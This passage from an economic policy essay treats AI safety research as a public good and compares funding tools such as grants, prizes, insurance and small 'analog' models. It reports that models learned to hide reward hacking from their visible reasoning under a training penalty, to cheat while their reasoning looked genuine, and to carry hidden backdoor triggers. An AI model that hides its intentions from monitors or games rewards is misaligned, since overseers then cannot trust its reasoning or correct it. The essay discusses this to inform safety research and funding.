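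Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that cheating had fallen by about a tenth.

In a comparable run without visible reasoning to penalise, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made those mentions disappear in the first run. But that run was small and not part of any product, so the same penalty might have a larger or smaller effect on a frontier model.

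The finding probably cost Google little, because the company analysed a training run it had already done. But few outsiders could have done the same analysis, since it required the model's reasoning from different stages of training, knowledge of what the penalty had acted on, and a similar run for comparison.

The finding takes almost no effort to read. The passage is a few lines long, and although it appears more than ninety pages into a public document, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quoted it on the forum LessWrong within days. The information is a public good in the strict sense, because any developer can now use it without leaving less for Google, and Google can't charge for it.

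Google's result was also partly known. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2025, reported that penalising bad reasoning made models more capable and better behaved when the training pressure was light, but that under heavier pressure the models learned to hide their intentions. Google's result is still useful because it comes from another company's models, and a company has little commercial reason to publish a confirmation of someone else's warning.

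### What it takes to use a finding

To apply Google's lesson, a developer has to stop rewarding or penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Google's penalty was accidental, so a rule against doing this is not enough. Engineers also have to check what text each automatic grader receives, and check again whenever someone changes the training system.

The developer also gives up the improvement that the OpenAI researchers saw under light pressure, so its next model may be slightly worse than that of a rival who ignores the advice. The developer still has to discourage the shortcuts in some other way, perhaps by rewriting the training tasks so that cheating no longer earns a good score.

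Other safety methods are expensive to run. If a monitoring system adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, a developer that spends $50 million a year on computing for that work would pay another $10 million a year to use the method, even though it could read about it for free.

A finding may also depend on the model studied. Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with open models and public tools. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some of the tests.

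The same experiments showed that a developer could follow Google's advice to leave a model's reasoning alone and still end up with reasoning that misleads its monitors. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its original version during training. With this penalty, the models in the experiments learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the task. A developer would have to test its own models to find out whether they do the same. This requires skilled staff, and is another example of the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal described.

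Tests spread more easily than training methods because running one requires only a finished model. Cheng points to CoTControl, which measures how well a model can control what its reasoning shows. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, but nobody knew that when Google released it because the test did not exist yet. Once the test was published, people could apply it to a model already in use.

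Some research needs access to the training of frontier models, which outsiders can get only from the developers. One solution is joint research. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as a tendency to deceive, more common in a model. Researchers at Apollo, an outside organisation, wrote the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Joint work lets several developers see a finding before it is published. But it depends on the developers' consent, so it is least likely where a company expects the results to embarrass it.

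### Findings that companies withhold

A finding becomes a public good only when somebody publishes it, because until then its owner can exclude others, as with the weights of a closed model. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies can restrict safety knowledge for a time, but that it eventually influences the whole field, where researchers have normally published freely. They add that countries leading in AI may withhold a safety advance that seems to give them a strategic advantage, even if sharing it would make AI safer for everyone.

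Google could have left the accidental penalty out of its report, and outsiders would probably never have heard of it. A company has more reason to stay silent about a less flattering finding, such as a dangerous fault in a product it is already selling, and readers of its reports can't tell what is missing.

That reason may be sound, since a rival could use evidence of how AI accelerates research to do the same. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Other developers and governments can read METR's conclusion but can't fully check it.

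The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy gives people time to make repairs, but it helps little unless those people learn what is wrong.

Pressure to publish could also discourage research. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if everyone regards AI safety as a public good, companies may do less safety research because they expect to pay for it themselves and then have to share the results. This is the same conflict between use and incentive that Arrow described. It matters most for findings a company could otherwise have sold or used to attract customers, and hardly at all for Google's, which was a by-product of ordinary training.

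### When a safety finding also makes models more capable

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "safety-capability paradox" for the difficulty of making AI safer without also making it more powerful. Better understanding of a model's internal workings, for example, could help people supervise it and also help them build a more capable one. They sort safety work into two groups:

| Easier to separate from capability | Closely tied to capability |
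|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Alignment research that requires advanced understanding of AI |
| Tests of safety properties | Evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to incidents | Improvements in reliability |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Methods for supervising AI systems at scale |

Dividing research by topic is a useful start, but topics are too broad. Evaluations appear in both columns. Blomquist and colleagues use interpretability as their example of the overlap, then include interpretability tools in the work that people can credibly separate from capability. Asking what a particular finding would allow someone to do is more informative. A developer who follows Google's finding leaves out a penalty, which gives nobody a new ability. But the OpenAI researchers' observation that a light penalty improves models could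 help a developer build a more capable one.

Developers quickly adopted training with human feedback because it made their models more useful as well as safer. They have less reason to adopt a finding that improves only safety, even though it is less dangerous to publish. The findings that most deserve public money may therefore be the ones developers are least likely to adopt.

The overlap between safety and capability research also makes it easy to mislabel work. Blomquist and colleagues describe "safety-washing", in which people present capability advances as safety advances. A public funder that accepted the safety label could pay for work that a company would have done anyway.

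In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness, including openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good for both people alive today and future generations. He was less sure about openness in source code and science, which benefits people in the short run but could intensify competition later.

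In slides for a talk, Bostrom (2017) observed that openness reduces the leading developer's advantage over its followers. A developer twelve months ahead can spend six months on extra safety work and still finish first. If published research cuts its lead to two months, it would fall behind by doing the same work. Bostrom worried that competitors in a close race would accept more risk to go faster.

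This is a reason to publish safety measures separately from the capabilities they protect, though that is not always possible. A method for supervising a very capable model may make little sense to someone who doesn't know how that model works, and a detailed explanation could reveal how to build it.

### Discovery and adoption are different kinds of public good

The economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods by whose efforts determine how much of the good there is. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reproduces his scheme and applies it to AI. Four of his five types are:

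| Type | What the supply depends on | Examples | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most successful effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |

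Economists also call a single-best-effort good a best-shot good. If five countries try to deflect an asteroid and one succeeds, the other four failures don't matter. With a weakest-link good, the worst performer sets the level for everyone. Writing *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the efforts of *n* countries or companies:

- Best-shot good: supply = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- Weakest-link good: supply = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

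Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot good, a category in which Barrett includes knowledge. Grace puts the technical problems of AI safety, considered alone, in the same category, and expects that some government would seriously try to solve them if countries weren't racing each other. Funding works well here because one successful, published project is enough, but every country able to pay may still wait for another to do it.

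Adoption is often closer to a weakest-link good, most clearly when the danger is deliberate misuse. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and nine of the models block 99% of requests for help with hacking while the tenth blocks 10%. A criminal who can choose among them will use the tenth, so the safeguards on the other nine protect hardly anyone from that criminal. If the tenth model has downloadable weights, its developer can't repair the safeguards on copies people already have.

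By contrast, each developer's precautions against accidents reduce the danger from its own models whatever the others do. Suppose four careful developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, a careless one has a 10% chance, and a new method would halve the risk for anyone who adopts it.

| Who adopts the method | Chance of at least one serious accident |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 17.0% |
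| The four careful developers | 13.5% |
| Only the careless developer | 12.4% |
| All five | 8.7% |

Safety is not a pure weakest-link good, because it improves when careful developers adopt the research. But one careless developer matters more than four careful ones, and is probably the least likely to read the research or act on it.

Adoption of safety methods already seems to lag behind their discovery. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods are not enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. One of its examples is preventing models from producing sexual images of children, where the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards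 that people can strip out.

This is the considered opinion of more than a hundred contributors, including people from the leading developers, but they do not count how many incidents were preventable. They also argue that sharing safety research often benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. That is plausible for sharing the research but less so for using it, which can slow a product down or make it more expensive.

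Funding research can still help with adoption if it makes a method cheaper to use. In the earlier example, each of the five developers would have paid $5 million to adopt a method that saved it only $4 million, so none adopted it. A further project that cut the cost of adoption to $3 million would have changed all five decisions without any new law. Such research helps developers that lack money or expertise, but not those that consider any delay too expensive or want to sell a model without safeguards.

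### How racing can offset a safety gain

Even a safety finding that every developer adopts may do less good than expected, because developers may respond to the lower risk by building AI faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the size of this effect in a theoretical model of three laboratories racing to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

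Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing to devote to making its models more capable. Faster progress improves its chance of winning a large commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research before the most dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin all three. Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

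A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* reflects how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.0825. If a rule bound all three laboratories, none would lose a head start, and the threshold for the industry as a whole would be only 0.0025.

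If a breakthrough makes each month of safety research more productive, less danger lies ahead. Another month of delay then removes less danger and no longer meets the threshold. The laboratories speed up until another month of delay would meet it again, or until they have no more computing power to move into research.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe at the old speed | Computing spent on capability research after the response | Risk after the response | Share of the safety gain lost |
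|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | – |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 44.0% | 29% |

The laboratories offset between 26 and 34% of the gain, so a breakthrough is likely to help less than its effect on a single model would suggest. Because most of the gain remains, the result is not an argument against safety research.

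The exact percentages deserve little weight. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18-month race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the numbers as illustrative. Gan also set *κ* so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing on capability research. The calculation therefore assumes a fierce race and can't show that one exists. In the model, each laboratory picks one speed for the whole period, spends a fixed 5% of its computing on safety, and ignores what it could earn from customers during the race.

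The estimated loss of 26 to 34% also assumes that all three laboratories benefit from the breakthrough at once and at no cost, so any failure to adopt it would add to that loss. It further assumes that the laboratories know how dangerous their work is and take the danger to themselves into account. A developer that gave no weight to catastrophe would already be going as fast as it could, so it would not speed up in response to the breakthrough.

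Slowing the race would be a mutual-restraint good in Barrett's scheme, and one laboratory slowing down alone achieves little. If one of the three laboratories in the model slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The risk falls to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction all three would achieve by keeping to the same pace.

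In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead or gain from racing, so all of them would slow to the best common pace and the risk would fall to about 6%. This is compatible with Bostrom's fear that openness about science would make the race worse, because laboratories compete harder when leads are small but have no reason to race when no lead is possible. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with delays, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish. Under these conditions, publishing more capability research is more likely to produce the close race Bostrom described than the slowdown in Gan's model.

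## Ways to pay for safety research and open models

Most ways of paying for research or open models address only one market failure. For example, a grant can pay for safety research that no company would have funded, but it gives developers no reason to use the findings.

| Instrument | Who pays | What the money buys | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Taxpayers or donors | An attempt, whatever the result | Rivals can copy findings | Funders must choose projects in advance |
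| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Part of a company's own research | Rivals can copy findings | Companies can relabel other work |
| Prize | Taxpayers or donors | A result that passes a test | Funders don't know who can succeed | Safety is hard to test |
| Purchase commitment | A future buyer | A finished product | Weak demand for safety | The buyer must specify the product |
| Buyout | Taxpayers | A closed product, which the government opens | High prices and underuse | The right price is hard to find |
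| Public computing and access | Taxpayers or developers | Chip time, or a model to study | Outsiders can't afford the equipment | Developers control access |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers | Cover and shared research | Spillovers and harm to outsiders | Insurers ignore losses above the limit |
| Rules on developers | Developers and their customers | Small open models, or computing for safety | Developers keep research material and computing for themselves | Compliance is hard to check |
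| Publicly built model | Taxpayers | An open model | Small markets get too few models | Models go out of date |

### Research grants

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia also support it.

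Individual grants from the Alignment Project range from £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the fund covers all of a project's eligible costs, usually paying each month after the researchers have spent the money and reported their progress. Universities and nonprofits receive grants, while companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

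The average grant is about £450,000, or roughly $600,000. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cover about four months' rent on the 64 chips recommended for a Kimi K3 service, with nothing left for salaries. The fund therefore also offers computing, including up to £5 million in cloud credits at launch, as DIGIT reported.

Grants suit exploratory work because the researchers get paid even if the idea fails. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project in which economists from Yale and MIT are studying how choosing what an AI system remembers or forgets could shape its behaviour. A company could hardly charge its rivals for such a general result. In another project, Stanford researchers aim to make training more predictable, but they will also test whether their method makes training faster and models better, which is work a developer might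 have paid for itself.

The government promised a second round of grants for summer 2026. The AI Security Institute now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. One-off funding makes it hard for universities to hire people for research that could take many years.

Private funders offer similar sums. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million through a 2025 call for technical safety research. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes a fund of about $10 million, mostly for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Developers also support outside research. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's training service for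 safety research on open-weight models. The credits cost the company less than their face value if it has spare capacity, and they introduce researchers to a product it sells.

### Tax credits

With a tax credit, the company chooses the project and the government covers a fixed share of the cost. Officials do not have to judge research proposals, but the government also pays for research that the company would have done anyway.

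Suppose a safety project would cost a developer $30 million and bring it $24 million in benefits. A 20% tax credit would just cover the $6 million gap. But if the developer already spends $250 million a year on safety research, the credit would cost the government $56 million, including $50 million for work the developer was already doing. A $6 million grant would have produced the same project. Governments can reduce this waste by giving the credit only for spending above a baseline, as the American research credit does.

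A tax credit also does little for a loss-making company unless the government pays out any unused credit in cash. Tax inspectors would need to tell safety research from other research, which developers themselves struggle to do. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the figure relies on approximate labels from a single week.

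### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize pays only for success, so the funder doesn't need to know in advance which team or method is best. The researchers bear the risk of failure. A team that would spend $2 million on a one-in-ten chance of winning needs a prize of at least $20 million to break even on average, and enough money to cover its costs until the judges decide.

Prizes work best when success is easy to recognise. In 1714 Britain offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, and judges could check a method by testing it on a voyage. There is no comparable test of whether a model will remain safe in new situations. Organisers could plant hidden faults in a model and reward the team that finds the most, but a method that finds planted faults might miss those that arise naturally in training.

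A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion this way to supply poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia.

A government could promise to pay more for AI systems with independently tested safeguards. If it spent $500 million a year on AI services and paid 10% extra for such systems, developers could compete for an extra $50 million a year. This would reward developers for adopting safety methods, whereas grants and prizes reward discovering them. But a developer might install the safeguards only in the version it sells to the government, so the contract would have to cover its other products too.

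### Buying a closed product and opening it

In 1839 the French government bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and made the process free to use. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to set the price for such purchases. The government would hold an auction to estimate what a patent is worth to private companies. It would then offer the owner that amount multiplied by a markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners. Most of the patents would become free for anyone to use. A few, chosen at random, would be sold to the highest bidder, which gives companies a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth.

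A government could try the same with a closed model's weights. The markup is meant to encourage invention, so it would be hard to justify for frontier models, where the likelier problem is that high prices limit use. Even without a markup, the auction could set the price too high. Suppose bidders value a model at $400 million, and its owner expects opening it to bring in $150 million in sales of other products. The owner would accept $250 million, but the auction would set the price at $400 million.

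The only serious bidders would be a few rival developers, which might bid partly to take a competitor off the market. Opening one model would also reduce the value of every similar closed model, a problem Kremer recognised with competing patents. A long auction could use up much of a model's commercial life, while a quick one would give the government little time to study how criminals might use the weights.

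Buyouts make more sense for closed safety tools, such as a program that detects when a model is hiding its plans. Such a tool could stay useful through several generations of models, and publishing it would usually be less dangerous than publishing frontier weights. If its owner earned $20 million from selling it to a few customers, a government could buy it for a small fraction of the cost of a model and let every developer use it.

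### Public computing and access to models

A government can also give researchers chip time, as the United States does through the National AI Research Resource pilot. This helps universities that have good ideas but can't afford the equipment. Chip time is rival, however, so someone has to decide who gets it.

To study a closed model, outsiders need access to it as well as chips. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, so it can do some research that universities can't. But that access depends largely on developers' cooperation. A government could make access a condition of public contracts, or require developers to publish something else for outsiders to study.

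### Small "analog" models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any developer that releases a frontier model to also publish an "analog", a much smaller model trained on the same data and then on the large model's answers. The analog would have 0.5 to 5% as many weights and come out one to three months later, under a licence that lets anyone use it for research. The scheme would be voluntary for the first year and compulsory after that.

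The economic argument comes from Arrow and Robert Solow, who in 1957 described technology as something that lets the same labour and equipment produce more. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that open analogs would help make up for the underinvestment Arrow described, because many more people could do research that every developer can use. The analogs would give researchers something to study, but the researchers would still need funding.

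Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759. This consists of $70,053 for training, $12,290 for learning from the large model, $8,603 for safety training and $1,813 for three years of hosting. Using a figure from a 2023 press report, they calculate that the total is about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

The estimate is probably much too low. An analog of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would need at least 14 billion weights. Upadhyay and colleagues also acknowledge that if two models train on the same data, the cost should be roughly proportional to their size. An analog of a model that cost $500 million to train would then cost between $2.5 million and $25 million. They reply that the developer could reuse its data and software, but this would save staff time, not chip time. They allow 5,700 chip-hours for training, whereas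 Meta reported using 1.3 million to train the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

A company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue can afford even $25 million. A more serious objection is that findings from small models may not apply to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model with 0.5 billion weights a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. The researchers suppressed the trigger by adjusting the model's internal activity, then adapted the adjustment to two larger models with the same trigger. In those models, the trigger had worked almost every time before the adjustment and worked less than 5% of the time after it.

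But the larger models had only 1.5 billion and about 3 billion weights. In another experiment they cite, researchers transferred adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, so the receiving model was at most eight times larger. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. The attempt to reproduce Anthropic's finding about cheating is another reason for caution, because the open models learned to cheat but only sometimes developed the wider misbehaviour.

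Developers may also worry about losing sales. According to the proposal, Meta saw no measurable loss of revenue from selling access after it released Llama. This is weak evidence about what would happen to Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta said at the time that selling access to models was not its business. An analog would also contain some of what the large model had learned, which could help rivals imitate the large model. The analog's small size would limit both this risk and the danger of misuse.

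Researchers can already study Kimi K3, which is far larger than most analogs would be, so an analog would be most useful when researchers want to know how one company's training data or methods affect its models. All four people behind the proposal work at Martian, an AI company, and one of them worked on the hidden-trigger experiment. A voluntary trial with two or three developers would show whether findings transfer before a government made the scheme compulsory.

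### Research paid for by compulsory insurance

If AI developers had to insure against catastrophes, their insurer would have a reason to prevent such events. Car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the American road-safety regulator did. Trout proposes requiring each of the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, such as an AI system disabling critical infrastructure.

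Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, so Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout would also have the government threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if developers did not form one. Developers could not meet the requirement through an insurer that covers only its parent company, because that would do nothing to make them cooperate.

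A single insurer covering all developers captures benefits of safety research that individual developers can't. In the earlier example, a safety method cost $200 million and would have saved each of five developers $100 million, so none would fund it. A mutual covering all five would save $500 million and could pay for the research out of their premiums. Competing insurers would have less reason to do so, since a rival could contribute nothing and still offer lower premiums to developers whose risk the research had reduced.

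Trout reports that insurers might charge 6 to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost a developer $200 million a year, though Trout expects a mutual to charge much less. If five developers each paid a mutual $100 million a year and it spent a tenth of their combined premiums on research, that would be $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project has awarded in total.

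But an insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit. Suppose a research project would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society would gain an expected $500 million a year, but an insurer liable for only $2 billion would save $1 million. Trout also doubts that insurers would fund new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' current products. And if courts held developers liable only for falling below the industry's usual standard, a single insurer might avoid research that would raise that standard. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

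### Whether customers or capability research should give up computing

A government could also require developers to use more of their computing power for safety research. Gan asks whether developers should take it from serving customers or from capability research.

Gan imagines a developer that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. As in Gan's model of three racing laboratories, development at that pace takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. A regulator wants to reduce the risk without customers losing more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during those 18 months.

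If the computing comes from what customers use, they get less service but new models arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, better models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time before each one. The developer also finishes its capability research later, so customers wait longer to get the use of those chips.

When customers pay, the share of computing used for safety research can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the risk falls to about 58%. Nearly three times as much computing makes safety research only about 36% faster, because Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no computing of its own and that the rest has diminishing returns. The risk falls further, to 51%, if the developer does more of the extra safety work early, because early findings protect against everything that follows.

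The better source of computing for safety work depends on how much of the developer's computing customers could use once the research is finished. If they could use more than 63.5% of it, a delay would hurt them a lot, so the computing for safety work should come from their share at the start. If they could use less, some should come from capability research too.

This answer changes easily with the assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64% of the computing, cutting it by a percentage point causes so little delay that this always sacrifices less than cutting service to customers. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability research instead of serving customers less. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability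 research's share could be below 64%. The threshold also ranges from 43% to 240%, depending on how quickly extra service loses value to customers.

The calculation covers a single developer, leaves out prices and represents rivals only by a 12-month limit on delay. Its most practical lesson is that, to enforce a rule, a regulator would need to know what the computing produced as well as which department used it. This is because, when safety research also makes models more capable, a rule fixed in advance can leave the risk about six percentage points higher than one chosen with full knowledge. Gan points out that the White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but sets aside no computing for safety research.

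### Publicly built open models

Governments can also pay for an open model directly. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation pledged $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build fully open models for scientific research over five years. The European Union is providing €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget of OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages. The Swiss initiative behind the open model Apertus has about 20 million francs and 10 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer. Renting those chip-hours at $3 each would cost $30 million.

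The next table compares these sums with a frontier training run costing $500 million, a round figure within the current range.

| Programme | Approximate value | Share of a $500 million run |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation and Nvidia | $152 million over five years | 30% |
| Swiss AI Initiative | $55 million, including chip time | 11% |
| OpenEuroLLM | $43 million | 9% |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | $40 million | 8% |
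| Alignment Project | $36 million | 7% |
| Astralis Foundation | $10 million | 2% |

All six together total about $340 million, less than the cost of one such run, and some of the money has to last for years. None of the public model projects could keep a model at the frontier, but they can still serve languages and scientific fields that companies neglect, and give researchers models whose training data they can inspect. The comparison matters less for safety grants, because many useful findings don't require training a frontier model.

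American public funding has also become less predictable. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress approved about $8.75 billion in the end, but a university can't easily hire people for a five-year project while its main funder may be about to lose half its budget.

### Crowding out and the supply of researchers

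Public money crowds out private money when it pays for something a company or donor would otherwise have funded. If a £1 million grant leads a charity to withdraw £400,000 from the same project, the project gains only £600,000. The £400,000 may still do some good if the charity spends it on other safety research.

Contributions from developers are harder to judge. OpenAI's £5.6 million makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and the company says the money complements its own alignment work. If OpenAI cut its internal research by the same amount, total research spending would not rise, though more of the findings might become public. The fund gained £12 million after its launch as new partners joined. Public money may have attracted private money, but some partners might have paid for similar research anyway.

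Extra funding can also go into higher pay instead of more research. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that American government spending on research had raised scientists' wages significantly, because the number of scientists grows slowly. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the spending's effect by 30 to 50%. The problem could be worse in alignment, where few people have much experience and developers can pay more than universities. The Alignment Project tries to increase the supply of researchers by inviting mathematicians, economists and others who are new to the subject.

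The field could probably use somewhat more money. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and paid for 60. Supporting everyone on the shortlist at the average grant would have cost about £45 million, or £18 million more than the fund had. Going much further would mean funding proposals that reviewers had rejected at the first stage, and the number of applications isn't evidence that those proposals were good. Expert supervision could also run short before money does, since each shortlisted team spends about four weeks improving its proposal with a researcher from the institute.

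### Choosing projects and publishing the results

The Alignment Project judges first-stage applications on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on the team's ability to deliver. At the final stage, each funder may also apply its own criteria, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the funders, could in principle favour research that helps their products over research that might embarrass them, though there is no evidence that they have. A public funder could still prevent this by letting only independent reviewers decide how to spend the taxpayers' share.

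Governments that fund research have interests of their own. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers wanted more emphasis on crime and national security. Research on less urgent problems can lose support after such a change, even if its scientific value is the same. Having several independent funders reduces that risk and gives unusual ideas more than one chance of funding.

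The public-goods argument for a grant depends on others being able to use the results. The Alignment Project lets researchers keep the intellectual property but takes a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. It decides any restrictions on publication case by case, and warns that projects with venture capital may have commercial information to protect. The licence would let the fund share a method with every developer, but it does not require anyone to publish.

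A clearer rule would require researchers to publish unless doing so would help someone cause serious harm. For example, a team that found a way to make models ignore their safeguards could tell the affected developers and give them 90 days to fix the models before publishing. Developers of open-weight models can't repair downloaded copies, so in that case the team might have to withhold the details for longer and publish only a general warning. Someone with no stake in the project should decide whether to withhold a result, because the researchers and the companies paying them could gain from calling an awkward or valuable result dangerous.
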